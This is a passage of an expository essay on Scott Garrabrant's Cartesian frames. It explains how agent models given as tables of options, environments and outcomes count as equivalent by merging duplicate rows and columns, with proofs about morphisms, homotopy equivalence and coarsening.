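# When two models of an agent count as the same: equivalence by outcomes

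## Agents, environments and outcomes as a table

A formal model of an agent usually specifies the options available to the agent, the environments it could face, and the outcome of each option in each environment. Two people can model the same agent differently. One may list more options or describe the outcomes in finer detail, and it is not obvious which of these differences matter. A natural proposal is to ignore differences that never affect the outcome. Two models then count as the same if they lead to the same outcomes in every environment, and the same test applies to two options within one model.

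The proposal has a precise form in the theory of Cartesian frames. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the theory in a series of online posts that begins with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020). Almost everything in the theory starts from a simple table.

### Reading the table

Suppose a person can go for a walk or stay at home, and there may or may not be bears about. The example is a trimmed version of one that Garrabrant (2020), in *Biextensional Equivalence*, uses for a different purpose. Put the person's options in the rows and the possible surroundings in the columns:

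| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| **walk** | w1: out walking, no bears about | w2: out walking, bears about |
| **home** | w3: at home, no bears about | w4: at home, bears about |

The table consists of three sets and a function. The rows form the set A = {walk, home} of the agent's *options*. The columns form the set E = {safe, bears} of *environment states*, each of which is one way everything outside the agent could be. The entries come from the set W = {w1, w2, w3, w4} of *outcomes*, which Garrabrant calls possible worlds. The function takes an option a and an environment state e and returns the outcome a·e in the corresponding cell, so walk·bears = w2.

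A *Cartesian frame* over W, or *frame* for short, is a triple (A, E, ·), where A and E are sets and · is a function from A × E to W. A frame contains no probabilities, so the table above is the same however likely bears are. It also contains no utilities and no representation of time.

The function need not reach every element of W, and it may reach the same element twice. In an example from Garrabrant, the modeller cares about bears only when the person is out walking and might meet one. Then w3 and w4 become a single outcome, "at home", and the bottom row has the same entry in both columns. The modeller chooses how much detail the outcomes include, and two options can differ in their outcomes only if that detail captures the difference.

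Swapping rows and columns gives another frame, the *dual*. The dual of (A, E, ·) is (E, A, ⋆), where e⋆a = a·e. For a table this is transposition, and doing it twice restores the original. The row "bears" in the transposed table has the entries w2 and w4. Transposing the table does not make the bears an agent, but the mathematics treats the two sides alike, so any definition for options has an exact counterpart for environment states, and any theorem about rows gives a theorem about columns. The modeller also draws the line between the two sides, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object to models of rational action that assume a clean one.

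### Options that are whole policies

Each row is an element of A, a possible way for the agent to be, which can include how the agent would respond to things it has not yet learnt. Garrabrant warns against reading the rows as actions, such as stepping through the front door.

Say the person can check for bears before deciding. The columns stay as they were, but there are now four options:

| | safe | bears |
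|---|---|---|
| **walk regardless** | w1 | w2 |
| **home regardless** | w3 | w4 |
| **walk if safe, home if bears** | w1 | w4 |
| **home if safe, walk if bears** | w3 | w2 |

Garrabrant builds the same table for a person who sees the weather before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. He points out that the bottom two rows can serve as the basic options just as well as the top two, though the top two at first seem to be the real options and the others complicated plans built from them. If we start from the bottom two, the basic choice is whether to match one's behaviour to the conditions or do the opposite, and "walk regardless" becomes the conditional plan (match if it is safe, mismatch if there are bears).

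A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's next action for every history of actions and observations. The number of policies grows quickly. If the person checks for bears on two successive mornings and decides each time whether to walk, there are two possible histories on the first morning, one for each result of the check. On the second morning there are eight, because a history then consists of the first result, the first action and the second result. A policy assigns "walk" or "home" to each of these ten histories, so a table of this two-day problem has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, one for each policy.

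Columns can be just as detailed. If the bears' location on the second day may depend on whether anybody walked on the first, an environment state has to specify the first day's conditions, the second day's conditions after a walk, and the second day's conditions after a day indoors. That gives eight columns, compared with four if the bears didn't react to walks. Garrabrant similarly describes the environment as the agent's uncertainty about what the world is as a function of its own behaviour. A column can also include other people and what they would do.

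### Where the picture comes from

Very little of this notation is new. Tables of options against states have been the standard way to set out a decision problem since the statistician Leonard Savage published his theory in 1954, as Johanna Thoma notes in a chapter on decision theory. In her example, a person decides whether to live on a boat that may or may not be seaworthy. Bradley's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* allows the options to be either actions or policies, much as Garrabrant does.

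In Savage's theory, an act is a function from states to consequences (his word for outcomes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention). Walking, for example, is the function that takes "safe" to w1 and "bears" to w2. Two acts with the same consequence in every state are therefore the same act by definition.

*Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2013) adopts a slightly different set-up, which goes back to Luce and Raiffa in 1957. It begins with a set of actions, a set of states and a function that assigns a consequence to each pair of action and state. Each action then induces a Savage act, which is a function from states to consequences. This is the same structure as a frame under other names. Unlike Savage's set-up, it allows two distinct actions to induce the same act. Likewise, two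 rows of a frame can have identical entries and still count as two elements of A until someone merges them.

Game theory supplies another ancestor, the *normal form* of a game: a table with one player's strategies in the rows, the other's in the columns, and a pair of payoffs in each cell. Garrabrant's illustration is an ultimatum game in which one player offers the other either 6 or 3 units out of 12, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The responder has four strategies, one of which is to accept 6 and refuse 3. Its row holds the payoffs (6, 6) and (0, 0), with the proposer's share first. A frame has outcomes where the game has payoffs, but one can get from one to the other: give each side a utility function, replace every outcome by the resulting pair of numbers, and the frame turns into the normal form. (Garrabrant concedes that it is a bit weird for the environment to have a utility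 function.)

The game's *extensive form*, a drawing of it as a tree of moves, shows that the responder hears the offer before answering, which the normal-form table does not show directly. Garrabrant summarises much of his project as trying to infer facts about time and information from only the pattern of which combinations lead to the same outcome.

Frames are exactly *Chu spaces*, which mathematicians already studied, mostly through category theory. Chu spaces generalise matrices and several kinds of algebraic structure. Garrabrant gave them a new name because he had a particular interpretation in mind, which suggests different questions. "Cartesian" refers both to Descartes, because each frame separates the agent from the world like a Cartesian soul, and to the Cartesian product A × E. "Frame" reflects the fact that this separation is one of many ways to divide up the world.

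### What an agent could do, before what it should do

Garrabrant's talk slides, *Cartesian Frames* (2020), list game theory, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's agent model and Judea Pearl's work on causality as the theory's three "conceptual parents". In Hutter's model, an agent and an environment exchange actions and observations over time, so actions, observations and time are built in from the outset. Pearl derives a causal diagram from a joint probability distribution over many variables. Garrabrant wants to derive control, observation, time and parts of agents from a frame in a similar way, and hopes that this will make the concepts less brittle in odd cases and less dependent on exactly where one draws the agent's boundary.

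A frame assumes that the agent can freely pick any row, so it cannot show whether something really has a choice. It also doesn't specify what the agent will pick or ought to pick.

In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) present the same restriction to philosophers as a merit. They observe that most formal work on practical rationality takes a set of acts as given and tries to identify the best one, whereas they study the set itself. Their notion of an act fits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases. They want to relate descriptions of a decision at different levels of detail. Savage had worried about this under the name of small worlds, because the best act in a simplified table may not be the best once the table includes more of what matters. They also want to describe how the acts of several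 agents combine into the acts of a group.

Garrabrant and colleagues write Newcomb's problem as an ordinary table with two rows and two columns. The rows are the person's options, taking an opaque box alone or taking it together with a second box, and the columns are whether the opaque box contains money or not. The problem is hard because somebody has filled or not filled the box according to a prediction of the person's choice, and the table does not show this. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities over environment states as future work. The lack of probabilities is a serious gap for questions about which choice is rational, but much less of one for questions about which options are distinct, because one can compare two rows entry by entry without knowing how likely any column is.

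### Three questions of sameness

The question "Are these the same?" can mean at least three things here, and an argument that answers it in one sense may not help answer it in the others.

Suppose the modeller splits "walk" into "walk, having laced the left boot first" and "walk, having laced the right boot first". If the outcomes do not include the order of lacing, the two rows have identical entries. Whether the rows count as one option or two is a question within a single frame.

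*Are two tables the same?* This question compares whole models. A second modeller might write the walk-and-bears table with the rows in the opposite order and the labels in French. The two tables would literally have no options in common, but hardly anybody would say that they describe different situations. Garrabrant and colleagues call such frames isomorphic, meaning that one can pair each row and column of one table with a row and column of the other so that all the entries agree. The table with the boots is not isomorphic to the original, because it has three rows and the original has two. Counting them as the same model requires a looser standard, and the reason for adopting that standard will probably be a view about the two boot-lacing options.

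Different mechanisms can carry out the same option. For example, two people might follow the policy "walk if safe, home if bears", one by reading the ranger's notice each morning and the other by going out to look for tracks. As long as both methods are accurate, both people occupy the same row. Calling that row one option does not imply that reading a notice and looking for tracks are the same process.

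However, a modeller can represent a difference in mechanism as a difference in options. Since an option is a way for the agent to be, "reads the notice" and "looks for tracks" can have separate rows. The modeller can also put the difference into the outcomes. The rows then differ because W distinguishes a morning spent reading from a morning spent looking at mud. Garrabrant notes that outcomes may include details about the agent and that options may specify more than the agent's actions. Whether two agents count as "the same" therefore depends on what the rows of the table are and what the outcomes record.

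This kind of sameness is called *extensional*. In mathematics, a function is defined by which output goes with each input, whatever method computes it. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time gives 5,050, and so does multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. The two methods also agree when 100 is replaced by any other positive whole number, so they compute the same function, though the first takes far longer. Treating options extensionally means treating each row as a function from environment states to outcomes, and counting two rows as the same when their functions are the same. Savage's acts are extensional from the start, but a frame's options are extensional only if one adopts this rule. Columns are also functions, from options to outcomes, and Garrabrant calls a frame *biextensional* when no two rows are the same function and no two columns are.

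Extensional sameness is always relative to a set of inputs. Squaring a number and leaving it unchanged are the same function if the only inputs are 0 and 1, but they differ on the input 2. Likewise, the two walkers share a row when the only columns are "safe" and "bears". Their rows differ if we add a column for a morning when there are bears about but rain has washed away their tracks, because the walker who reads the notice stays at home and the other goes for a walk.

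## Merging options and environments that never differ in outcome

Suppose a modeller adds two distinctions to the walk-and-bears table: which boot the walker laces first, and whether the bears are brown or black. The outcomes record neither, so the new table has three rows and three columns but still only four different entries:

| | safe | brown bears | black bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| **walk, left boot first** | w1 | w2 | w2 |
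| **walk, right boot first** | w1 | w2 | w2 |
| **home** | w3 | w4 | w4 |

Most people would say that this table and the original describe the same situation. Garrabrant and colleagues start from the same intuition that two rows with exactly the same outcomes are the same act to the agent, so a spare copy of a row gives the agent no extra choice. Proving anything with this idea requires an exact relation between frames that ignores spare copies and nothing else.

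### Three grades of sameness

Identity is the strictest relation. Two frames C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) over the same set W of outcomes are identical if A = B, E = F and the two functions agree everywhere. Frames that differ only in their row labels are therefore not identical.

C and D are isomorphic, written C ≅ D, if the rows of C can be matched one-to-one with the rows of D, and the columns of C with the columns of D, so that all the entries agree, regardless of labels. Garrabrant almost always works with isomorphism or a looser relation, so he often leaves the labels off his tables.

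Outcome equivalence, written C ≃ D, also ignores duplicates (Garrabrant calls it biextensional equivalence). Two frames are outcome equivalent if they become isomorphic when we merge all duplicate rows and all duplicate columns. Identical frames are isomorphic, and isomorphic frames are outcome equivalent. But the French labels show that isomorphic frames need not be identical, and the table with boots and two kinds of bears shows that outcome equivalent frames need not be isomorphic.

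None of these relations allows us to rename or merge outcomes. The version of the table with a single outcome "at home", for example, is not outcome equivalent to the original, because its entries are different. Equivalent frames have the same set of entries, which Garrabrant calls the *image*. Comparing images is a quick way to show that two frames are not equivalent, but it can't show that they are. The transposed walk-and-bears table has the same image as the original, but no reordering of its rows and columns turns it into the original.

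### Removing duplicates from a table

Two options a₀ and a₁ are duplicates, written a₀ ~ a₁, if a₀·e = a₁·e for every environment state e. Two environment states e₀ and e₁ are duplicates if a·e₀ = a·e₁ for every option a. Being duplicates is an equivalence relation in both cases, since duplicates are equal as functions. Write â for the class of a and Â for the set of all these classes, and likewise ê and Ê for the environment states. The *collapse* of C is the frame Ĉ with options Â, environment states Ê, and entry a·e for â and ê.

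This last clause defines the entry for two classes by picking a member of each, so we need to check that the choice doesn't affect the entry. Suppose a₀ ~ a₁ and e₀ ~ e₁. Then a₀·e₀ = a₁·e₀, because the rows for a₀ and a₁ agree in every column, and a₁·e₀ = a₁·e₁, because the columns for e₀ and e₁ agree in every row. So a₀·e₀ = a₁·e₁.

For a finite table, the collapse amounts to deleting spare copies. In the table above, the first two rows are duplicates. Deleting the second leaves two rows and three columns:

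| | safe | brown bears | black bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| **walk, left boot first** | w1 | w2 | w2 |
| **home** | w3 | w4 | w4 |

The last two columns are duplicates, and deleting one of them leaves a two-by-two table with the rows (w1, w2) and (w3, w4). This table is the same as the original except for the labels. The definition that uses classes also covers infinite tables, where deleting copies one by one might never end.

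The result is the same whether we start with the rows or the columns, because deleting a spare row doesn't change which columns are duplicates. Columns that agree in every row still agree in the rows that remain. Columns that differ still differ, because if they differed in the deleted row, they also differ in the identical row that we kept. By transposition, deleting a spare column doesn't change which rows are duplicates.

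This argument depends on the rows and columns forming plain sets. In *The separated extensional Chu category*, Barr (1998) also allows them to form spaces with additional structure, and there the order can matter. In his counterexample, both rows and columns are infinite sequences of numbers whose absolute values have a finite sum, and each entry is the sum of the products of corresponding terms. No two rows are duplicates in the ordinary sense, but the counterpart of merging in this setting also adds limit points. Starting with the rows enlarges the space of rows and leaves the columns alone, while starting with the columns does the opposite, and in both cases the second step changes nothing. Barr also gives a condition that rules out such cases, and plain sets satisfy it.

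Each class of outcome-equivalent frames therefore contains exactly one duplicate-free frame, up to relabelling. It contains at least one because the collapse of any member has no duplicates and is equivalent to that member. Any two duplicate-free frames in the class are isomorphic, because their collapses are isomorphic and collapsing a duplicate-free frame changes only its labels. To decide whether two finite frames are outcome equivalent, one can therefore collapse both and check whether reordering the rows and columns of their tables makes them match.

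A commenter under *Biextensional Equivalence* describes the relation using edits that either copy a row or column or delete one that has a copy. Two finite frames are outcome equivalent when a series of these edits turns one into the other, apart from the labels.

### Duplicates before Cartesian frames

Mathematicians were studying duplicate rows and columns long before Garrabrant interpreted the rows as options. Po-Hsiang Chu's construction appeared in 1979 as an appendix to a monograph by Barr, and the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt and his collaborators later wrote a series of papers on Chu spaces. A Chu space with no duplicate rows is *separated* or *separable*, one with no duplicate columns is *extensional*, and one that meets both conditions is *biextensional*. *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* (2024) tentatively credits Barr with first considering the two conditions.

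*Bifinite Chu Spaces* (2009) explains the first condition with an analogy from topology. The rows are the points of a space, the columns are its open sets, and each entry records whether the point lies in the set. The rows are all distinct exactly when the space is T₀, meaning that for any two points, some open set contains one but not the other.

For an example from quantum mechanics, Abramsky (2009), in *Big Toy Models*, builds a table with a row for each non-zero vector in a Hilbert space, the kind of vector space in which physicists represent quantum states. The columns are yes/no questions about the system, each represented by a closed subspace, and each entry is the probability of "yes". Multiplying a vector by a non-zero number leaves its row unchanged, because the factor cancels in the formula for the probabilities. If two vectors are not multiples of each other, their rows differ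 in at least one column. The question represented by the line through the first vector has a "yes" probability of 1 for that vector and less than 1 for the other.

So two rows in this table are duplicates exactly when their vectors lie on the same line through the origin, and merging all the vectors on a line gives what physicists already regard as a pure state. The merging rule therefore agrees here with physicists' independent view of which differences in notation don't matter. This doesn't show that merging is right for agents, because Abramsky's rows are states of a physical system rather than options.

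### Maps from one frame to another

The definition so far compares two frames by reducing each one separately. One can also compare them through maps between the frames, as most of Garrabrant's later proofs do.

A *morphism* from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g carries options forward, from C to D. The function h carries environment states back, from D to C.

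*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, another post in Garrabrant's series, describes a morphism as an interface that lets the agent of C play the game of D. The agent has C's options and is prepared for C's environment states, but it faces a state f of D. The function h translates f into a state of C, and g translates the agent's option a into an option of D. The equation requires a·h(f), the outcome the agent expects from C's table, to equal g(a)⋆f, the outcome that occurs.

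Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. The entries are numbers for how much she likes each outcome:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She then discovers a road through the countryside that is worth 6 in any weather, which adds a third row to the table. There is a morphism from the two-road frame to the three-road frame in which g sends each road to itself and h sends each kind of weather to itself. This means that a driver who knows only two roads can still get by in a world with three. There is no morphism in the other direction, because g would have to send the countryside road to a road with an entry of 6, and the two-road table has no 6.

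Two large frames picked at random typically have no morphism between them, but having morphisms in both directions doesn't make two frames the same. Suppose a frame has a single cell containing 5. We can map the driver's two-road frame to it by sending both roads to the only option and the only environment state back to "cloud", where both roads are worth 5. We can map the single-cell frame to the driver's by sending the only option to "highway", which is worth 5 in all weathers. Both pairs of functions satisfy the equation, although the driver has a real choice of roads and the other agent has no choice. To tell whether two frames are the same, we also need to check what happens when we map from one to the other and back.

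### Returning to the same place, up to duplicates

To compose a morphism from C to D with one from D to a third frame, we apply the two option functions in order and the two environment functions in reverse order. C and D are isomorphic if some morphism φ from C to D and some morphism ψ from D to C undo each other exactly, so that composing them in either order leaves every option and every environment state unchanged. Isomorphism is too strict to equate the table with the boots and the two-by-two table. The two-by-two table doesn't distinguish which boot came first, so mapping to it and back may turn "right boot first" into "left boot first". We want to allow a round trip to swap duplicates but not to change anything else.

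Garrabrant makes this precise with a definition borrowed in name from topology. Two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) from C to D are *homotopic* if the mixed pair (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism. He says himself that the definition has no obvious interpretation at first, but a short calculation supplies one. If all three pairs are morphisms, then for every a and f

g₀(a)⋆f = a·h₁(f) = g₁(a)⋆f.

The first equality comes from the mixed pair and the second from (g₁, h₁). So g₀(a) and g₁(a) have the same outcome in every state f, which makes them duplicates in D. Similarly, a·h₀(f) = g₀(a)⋆f = a·h₁(f), so h₀(f) and h₁(f) are duplicates in C. Homotopic morphisms can therefore differ only in which duplicates they map to.

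Suppose someone calls heads or tails before a coin lands, and the outcomes are "right" and "wrong". Leaving everything unchanged is a morphism from this frame to itself. Swapping heads and tails in both the call and the coin is another, because this doesn't change whether a call is right. But swapping them only in the coin turns every right call into a wrong one, so the mixed pair is not a morphism, and the two morphisms are not homotopic.

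Two frames C and D are *homotopy equivalent* if there are morphisms φ from C to D and ψ from D to C such that each round trip is homotopic to the identity on the frame where it starts. The morphisms above between the driver's frame and the single cell don't meet this condition, because the round trip turns "seaside" into "highway", and these are not duplicates.

Homotopy equivalence and outcome equivalence are the same relation. Garrabrant's proof begins with frames that have no duplicates. Suppose two such frames, C and D, are homotopy equivalent. The round trip from C to D and back takes each option a of C to a duplicate of a, which must be a itself because C has no other duplicates of a. The same holds for the environment states of C and for both sides of D. The morphisms φ and ψ therefore undo each other exactly, so the frames are isomorphic. Conversely, isomorphic frames are homotopy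 equivalent, because morphisms that undo each other exactly also do so up to duplicates.

The next step is to show that every frame C is homotopy equivalent to its own collapse Ĉ. We need a morphism in each direction:

- From C to Ĉ, send each option a to its class â, and send each class of environment states back to some member of that class.
- From Ĉ to C, send each class of options to some member of that class, and send each environment state e back to its class ê.

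It makes no difference which members we choose. In the table with the boots, we might let "left boot first" represent the walking options and "brown bears" represent the bears. Both pairs of maps satisfy the equation for morphisms, because a class and its members have the same outcomes. The round trip from Ĉ takes each class to a member and back to the same class, so it is the identity. The round trip from C takes each option to the representative of its class, which is either the same option or a duplicate of it. If we combine this map on options with the identity on environment states, the result is still a morphism, because replacing a row with a duplicate changes no outcome. The round trip is therefore homotopic to the identity.

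Suppose C and D are homotopy equivalent. Each is also homotopy equivalent to its own collapse, so by transitivity the two collapses are homotopy equivalent to each other. Since the collapses have no duplicates, they are isomorphic, which is what outcome equivalence means. Conversely, if the collapses are isomorphic, then they are homotopy equivalent, and so C and D are too, again by transitivity. Garrabrant proves that homotopy equivalence is transitive by showing that composing homotopic morphisms gives homotopic morphisms.

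He keeps both definitions because they suit different tasks. With two small tables, deleting the duplicates is much quicker than searching for morphisms. For a proof about frames of unknown size, writing down two morphisms and checking the round trips is usually easier.

### Bystanders, all-powerful agents and empty tables

The relation sorts the smallest frames into a few types. If the agent has only one option, the table has one row. Two columns are duplicates whenever they have the same entry, so the collapse has one column for each outcome that occurs. For someone with a broken leg who can only stay at home, the row is (w3, w4). Garrabrant interprets such a frame as the perspective of a bystander who controls nothing and only observes which outcome the environment brings about.

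An agent can have many options and still be a bystander in this sense. If a prisoner can pace the cell in a hundred ways but the choice never affects the outcome, all hundred rows are duplicates and the collapse has a single row.

Transposing the bystander's table gives a frame with one column, in which the agent faces no uncertainty and each option amounts to choosing an outcome directly. If the modeller assumes there are no bears, the column contains w1 and w3, and the person chooses between them. Garrabrant calls such an agent all-powerful when its options cover the whole of W. If they cover only a subset S, he describes it as an all-powerful agent that has committed to staying within S. The bystander's counterpart to this commitment is a promise from the environment that the outcome will lie in S. In both cases, the agent's power or lack of it is relative to the outcomes the modeller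 has listed, so the person in this example can choose only between an afternoon outdoors and an afternoon indoors.

The two types overlap only when every cell of a non-empty table has the same entry. The collapse is then a single cell, and its agent is both a bystander and all-powerful over the one outcome in the table.

The definition of a frame also allows a table with no rows or no columns. Suppose a frame has no options but a thousand environment states. Two columns are duplicates unless they differ in some row, and there are no rows, so all thousand are duplicates and the collapse keeps one. Likewise, a frame with many options and no environment states collapses to one option and no environment states. A frame with neither is its own collapse. These three collapsed frames are the only duplicate-free frames with an empty image, meaning that no outcome occurs in them. No two of them are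 equivalent, because a relabelling can't match one row or column with none.

There is exactly one morphism from the frame with no options and one environment state to any given frame, because there are no options to map and every environment state of the given frame must map back to that single state. By transposition, there is exactly one morphism from any given frame to the frame with one option and no environment states.

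### Building larger frames from equivalent parts

If outcome-equivalent frames are to count as the same, it must not matter which one we use as a component of a larger model. Garrabrant checks this for three operations.

The dual is the easiest case. Transposing a table turns duplicate rows into duplicate columns and vice versa, so collapsing and transposing give the same result in either order. The duals of equivalent frames are therefore equivalent.

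The other two operations combine a pair of frames. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, a later post in the series, illustrates them with a mining robot and a drilling robot, either of which an AI supervisor can take over. In the *sum*, the supervisor decides which robot to control and then selects its action, while the other robot runs on its own. Each option of the sum is therefore an option from one of the two frames, and each environment state specifies a state for both frames, since the supervisor might pick either robot. In the *product*, something in the supervisor's environment, such as a human operator, decides which robot the supervisor will control. Each option therefore specifies what to do with each robot, and each environment state comes from one of the two frames.

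Say the mining robot's frame has 2 options and 3 environment states, and the drilling robot's has 4 options and 5 environment states. The sum has 2 + 4 = 6 options and 3 × 5 = 15 environment states. The product has 2 × 4 = 8 options and 3 + 5 = 8 environment states.

Replacing the mining robot's frame C with an equivalent frame C′ produces an equivalent sum. There are morphisms between C and C′ whose round trips only swap duplicates. We extend them to the sums by having them act on the mining part as before and leave the drilling part unchanged. The extended pairs are still morphisms, and their round trips still only swap duplicates. The result for products follows by transposition, because the product of two frames is the dual of the sum of their duals. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar claim for the operations that restrict an agent's options or split an agent into parts.

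Combining two duplicate-free frames can create new duplicates. Suppose each robot has an option that leads to the outcome "all work stops" whatever its environment does. Even if neither frame contains duplicates, their sum has two rows with that outcome in every column. Replacing any component with its collapse keeps the whole in the same equivalence class, but the whole may need to be collapsed again.

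### Is the collapse natural?

The proof that a frame is equivalent to its collapse involved arbitrary choices. For example, to define a morphism from the table with the boots to its collapse, we had to send the merged column "bears" back to either "brown bears" or "black bears". In the comments under *Biextensional Equivalence*, a reader asked whether the collapse has a universal property, meaning a description in terms of morphisms that singles it out without such choices. Another commenter suggested that the collapse is a *reflector*, which would mean that each frame has a map to its collapse through which every morphism from that frame to a duplicate-free frame passes in exactly one way. The reader objected that the map on options is clear, but the map on environment states requires choosing representatives, and there is apparently no natural way to choose them.

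A later reply argued that the usual definition requires only that a suitable map exist, not that it be unique. A small example counts against this defence. In it, a person can only stay at home, and the table has separate columns for brown and black bears, both with the entry w4. The table collapses to a single cell, and there are two morphisms from the table to that cell, one for each choice of representative column. If the collapse were a reflector, one of these would be the special map, and the other would be that map followed by a morphism from the cell to itself. The only such morphism is the identity, so the two morphisms would have to be equal, but they are different.

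The reader proposed avoiding the choice of representatives by using an intermediate frame R, formed by merging only the rows of C, with options Â and environment states E. One morphism, from C to R, sends each option to its class and leaves the environment states unchanged. Another, from the full collapse Ĉ to R, leaves the classes of options unchanged and sends each environment state to its class. Both morphisms go into R, so they connect C with Ĉ without giving a direct map from one to the other.

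Barr's paper, published more than twenty years earlier, supports the proposal by proving that merging duplicate rows is a reflection and that merging duplicate columns is a *coreflection*, the same thing with the arrows reversed. Doing both at once is difficult because the natural map for rows leads out of the frame and the natural map for columns leads into it. Abramsky avoids this difficulty by starting from frames whose columns are already distinct. The full collapse of such a frame merges only rows, and he shows that it is a reflection.

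Even without a natural map from each frame to its collapse, the collapse treats morphisms consistently. Morphisms send duplicates to duplicates. If a₀ and a₁ are duplicates in C, then for every f

g(a₀)⋆f = a₀·h(f) = a₁·h(f) = g(a₁)⋆f,

so g(a₀) and g(a₁) are duplicates in D. A morphism from C to D therefore determines a morphism between the collapses without any choices, and *The Double Category of Paired Dialgebras on the Chu Category* (2018) accordingly treats the collapse as a functor, which is a construction that carries over morphisms as well as objects and preserves their composition. Two morphisms become equal after the collapse exactly when they are homotopic. The two maps from the stay-at-home table to the single cell are homotopic, so if we count homotopic morphisms as the same, the choice between brown and black bears disappears along with the problem it caused.

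## Whether options with the same outcomes are the same option

The mathematics of the collapse does not oblige anyone to use it. A modeller could accept every theorem about outcome equivalence and still maintain that lacing the left boot first and lacing the right boot first are two options that happen to have the same outcomes. The case for treating them as one option rests on an argument like this:

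1. The outcomes record everything that matters about a choice.
2. An option affects what happens only through its row, that is, through the outcome it has in each environment state.
3. So duplicates, which have identical rows, differ in nothing that matters.
4. So a model should not tell duplicates apart.

Savage (1972) reaches much the same conclusion in one step in *The Foundations of Statistics*. If two acts had the same consequences in every state, he writes, there would be "no point in considering them two different acts at all". He needs only one step because he counts anything that may happen to the person as a consequence, and his examples include money, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. If something about a choice matters to the person, it belongs in the consequences, so premise 1 is nearly true by definition.

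Garrabrant gives a different reason in *Biextensional Equivalence*. He likes outcome equivalence because it lets him be "less realist" about options and environment states and attend only to how outcomes differ. He doesn't think there is one true way to divide a situation into an agent and its surroundings, and it would be odd to hold this view and also insist that there is a fact about how many copies of a row the agent has. An outcome can include details about the agent, so a modeller who wants to keep a difference between two options can include it in their outcomes.

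This explains why someone with Garrabrant's aims would want to merge duplicates, but I don't think it can replace premise 1. The modeller chooses the set of outcomes just as freely as the options and environment states, so being less realist about the options and environment states isn't by itself a reason to trust that the outcomes record the right things.

### Thinking of red or green on a walk

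Garrabrant illustrates the point about details with a person who has two unrelated choices: whether to walk or stay at home, and whether to think about green or red. Suppose the outcomes include the colour. Each of the outcomes w1 to w4 in the walk-and-bears table then splits into a green version and a red version:

| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| **walk, think green** | g1 | g2 |
| **walk, think red** | r1 | r2 |
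| **home, think green** | g3 | g4 |
| **home, think red** | r3 | r4 |

All eight entries are different, so nothing merges and the person has four options. If the outcomes leave out the colour, g1 and r1 both become w1, g2 and r2 become w2, and so on. Both walking rows become (w1, w2) and both home rows become (w3, w4). Merging the duplicates leaves the original table, in which the person has two options.

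A reader asked in the comments whether the model with eight outcomes and the model with four are equivalent. Another commenter correctly replied that they aren't, because they have no outcome in common. The merging rule therefore doesn't settle whether thoughts matter. Someone who uses four outcomes has already decided that they don't, while using eight leaves the question open.

### Coarsening and refining

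Going from eight outcomes to four is an example of coarsening. Let p be a function from a detailed set of outcomes W onto a less detailed set V. To coarsen a frame (A, E, ·) over W, we keep its options and environment states and replace each entry a·e with p(a·e). In the example, p(g1) = p(r1) = w1.

Coarsening never separates duplicates, because if a₀·e = a₁·e for every e, then p(a₀·e) = p(a₁·e) for every e. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a later post in Garrabrant's series, shows that coarsening also preserves equivalence between whole frames. Suppose C and D are equivalent, with functions g and h that satisfy a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f. Applying p gives p(a·h(f)) = p(g(a)⋆f), so the same functions form a morphism between the coarsened frames. Going from one frame to the other and back still only swaps duplicates.

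The converse fails, because two frames can be equivalent at one level of detail and differ at a finer one. For example, a second person who can only think about green has just the rows (g1, g2) and (g3, g4). Her table is not equivalent to the one with four rows, because it contains no red outcomes. But if the outcomes leave out the colour, both tables collapse to the walk-and-bears table.

Garrabrant and colleagues use coarsening to simplify a decision about a snack. The agent can ask for chocolate or not, and there may be an orange or an apple available, with or without chocolate. The outcomes are which snack the agent gets:

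| | orange | apple | orange and chocolate | apple and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| **don't ask** | orange | apple | orange | apple |

This table has no duplicates. Now replace each snack by how much the agent enjoys it, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate:

| | orange | apple | orange and chocolate | apple and chocolate |
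|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The kind of fruit no longer matters, so the columns merge in pairs into two, "fruit only" and "fruit and chocolate", while the two rows stay separate. But if the agent enjoyed chocolate no more than fruit, every entry would be 2 and the rows would merge as well. Asking and not asking would then count as one option, although they can get the agent different food. When the outcomes are levels of enjoyment, two options merge whenever the agent would be indifferent between their results in every environment state. Many people would prefer to say that these are two options and that the agent has no reason to care which it takes.

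Refining is harder than coarsening because each coarse outcome has several detailed versions, and the coarse table doesn't determine which one occurs. Garrabrant has the environment determine it. Each new column pairs an old column with a function q that assigns one detailed version to every coarse outcome. With two versions of each of w1 to w4, there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions, so the two columns of the walk-and-bears table become 32.

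Garrabrant proves that this way of refining preserves equivalence. If two rows both have the entry w1 in some column, both have q(w1) in the refined column, so they remain duplicates. However, this refinement doesn't recover the table we started with, because the environment, rather than the person, now chooses what the person thinks about. A refinement can separate duplicates only if the added detail depends on the option in a way that the old outcomes didn't capture. For instance, recording which boot came first will separate the two ways of lacing boots, but recording the weather in more detail won't.

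### When it matters how something comes about

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that people care about how they act as well as about what results. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used fair lotteries to make this objection to a standard theory of social choice. Suppose a parent has one treat and two children, Ann and Bob, and can either hand the treat to Ann or toss a coin for it:

| | heads | tails |
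|---|---|---|
| **hand it to Ann** | Ann has the treat | Ann has the treat |
| **toss for it** | Ann has the treat | Bob has the treat |

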